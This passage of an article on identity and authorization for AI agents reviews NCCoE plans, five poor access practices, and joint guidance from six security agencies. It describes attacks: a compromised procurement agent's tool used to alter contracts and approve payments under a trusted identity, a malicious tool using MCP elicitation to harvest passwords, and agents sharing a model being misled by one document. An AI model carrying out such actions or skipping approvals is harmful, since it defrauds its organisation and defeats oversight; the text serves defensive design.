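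The NCCoE has since posted a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. It now publishes material and reviews feedback on a rolling basis, with no fixed comment period, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for all AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed them to use it but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

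The NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories and the lessons from building them. In November the demonstration project was still being planned. A company deploying agents this year can use the underlying standards and NIST's general advice, but it has no tested NCCoE design to copy.

### Five poor practices

In *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo identify five practices that repeat old mistakes in access control. For each one they explain the attraction and point to alternatives:

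| Practice | Why people do it | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a person's credentials with an agent | It quickly gives the agent access to data and applications | A separate identity for the agent, tied to its user |
| Using static or long-lived keys | It is often the fastest way to build a prototype | Short-lived tokens for one service, tied to a cryptographic key |
| Granting broad access | Older systems offer only broad roles, and permissions accumulate | Permissions for specific actions, checked by a policy service |
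| Running agents under local user accounts | It is convenient, and many developers prefer to work locally | A hardened agent program or an isolated environment |
| Relying heavily on human approval | It appears to keep a person accountable | Approval of a plan, with fewer interruptions |

These practices often occur together. A developer who runs a coding agent under their own account gives it their identity, all their permissions and any keys stored in their files. The PocketOS deletion involved some of the same practices.

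One proposed remedy for stolen tokens is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key held by the software using it. It would do little for an agent running under a developer's account if a malicious script on the same machine could also use the key. The agent therefore needs an isolated environment as well as DPoP, so that other software cannot use its key.

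For broad access, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend structured permission requests and transaction tokens. They also mention AuthZEN, a common interface that lets applications consult an outside policy service. Without such an interface, the manufacturer might have to write separate connections from its policy engine to the contract store, the purchasing system and the mail server.

Human approval can itself lead to credential sharing. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information partway through a task, such as which valve size a buyer wants. The same kind of prompt could ask for the buyer's password, and a buyer used to answering the agent's questions might type it in. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance, but a malicious tool can ignore that guidance.

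Consumer agents are harder to control, because a shop or a bank does not manage its customers' software. If a customer gives an agent their password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is working on authenticators for agents that would be bound to a user's identity. This work is at an early stage.

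### Guidance from six security agencies

National cybersecurity agencies have been more cautious about where to use agents. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, according to an announcement by CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

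The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or eliminated before automating it with an agent.

One of its scenarios resembles the valve purchase. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises one of the procurement agent's low-risk tools and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

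The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to all others. A central policy decision point should check each request while the agent runs. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this itself can skip the approval.

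Taken literally, the limit to low-risk work would rule out the purchasing agent as first described, because it reads confidential prices. The two-agent version comes closer to meeting the limit, but the agent that compares the offers still handles confidential data, so the manufacturer would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The advice on human approval is difficult to apply as written. The agencies list outbound network traffic, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that may need approval. If the buyer had to approve every connection to three suppliers, they would face the stream of prompts that Fisher and Galluzzo warn about. The buyer could instead approve the three destinations once and be asked again only for a new one, which would satisfy the purpose of both recommendations.

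The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and requiring a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model and read the same malicious document may make the same mistake, so their agreement offers less protection than it seems to. A reviewing agent that sees only the proposed order and the buyer's instructions would be more independent.

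The document recommends more than 100 practices without ranking them. A large bank might work through them all, but a manufacturer with one IT manager needs to know which five to do first. For the purchasing agent, I would probably not start with the more elaborate suggestions, such as reputation scores for agents.

Separate credentials, a cap on orders and a short list of outside destinations would each prevent a specific failure in the valve purchase.

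### Why available controls go unused

Convenience is probably the main reason companies use shared keys. Fisher and Galluzzo describe companies under pressure to show a return on their AI spending, and a shared key gets a prototype working the same day. In a comment on their post, someone from Atsign argued that these habits persist because they were the fastest option, and that "you do not fix that with guidance." Atsign makes an identity product for agents, so the commenter has something to promote, but Microsoft's automatic migration supports the point. It gives agents an identity without requiring each department to find time for the work.

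Microsoft's outbound proxy is off by default, so a company has no control over that traffic until an administrator turns it on. Another setting, when enabled, lets any user in the company create an agent blueprint. This makes it easy to create agents through the approved route, but it can also leave the company with hundreds of agents that nobody planned for.

Older systems without an API are still harder to connect to agents that have their own identities. Entra agent identities cannot use Microsoft's sign-in pages, so they cannot use single sign-on to enter a web application as an employee would. Microsoft advises connecting through an API instead. If the manufacturer's purchasing application has no API, neither route is available to an agent with its own identity. An agent could still get in through the buyer's open session, but that is poor practice. The company can pay for an API, or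 leave that application out of the agent's job and have the buyer enter the order.

Microsoft acknowledges that its usual workflow for requesting an administrator's consent does not work correctly for agents, so users have to contact the administrator directly. An administrator who receives many requests may be tempted to grant one broad permission instead.

Cost matters most for the controls beyond basic identity. Microsoft has described Agent ID as available to all Entra customers, but according to the change tracker, it replaced its earlier licence requirements for agent sign-in rules with a requirement for Agent 365, which is sold separately and included in the Microsoft 365 E7 plan. A small company could therefore have an identity for each agent but be unable to afford the sign-in rules that use it. Companies also have to pay for the staff time needed to write the policies, update the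 alerts and answer the sponsors' questions.

A lack of agent-specific standards is a weaker reason to wait inside a single company, because OAuth and SPIFFE already allow separate identities, short-lived credentials and limited tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo want organisations to build on these standards now. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, objected that an agent inherits its operator's weaknesses, including those of the operator's administrators, key management and policy systems. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust the others' arrangements without being able to inspect them.

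That objection is weak for the purchasing agent's access to the manufacturer's own contract store, because the manufacturer runs both the agent and the store. It is much stronger for the third supplier's agent, because the supplier's signature can be valid even when an attacker controls its administrator's account, and no setting in the manufacturer's directory would reveal this.
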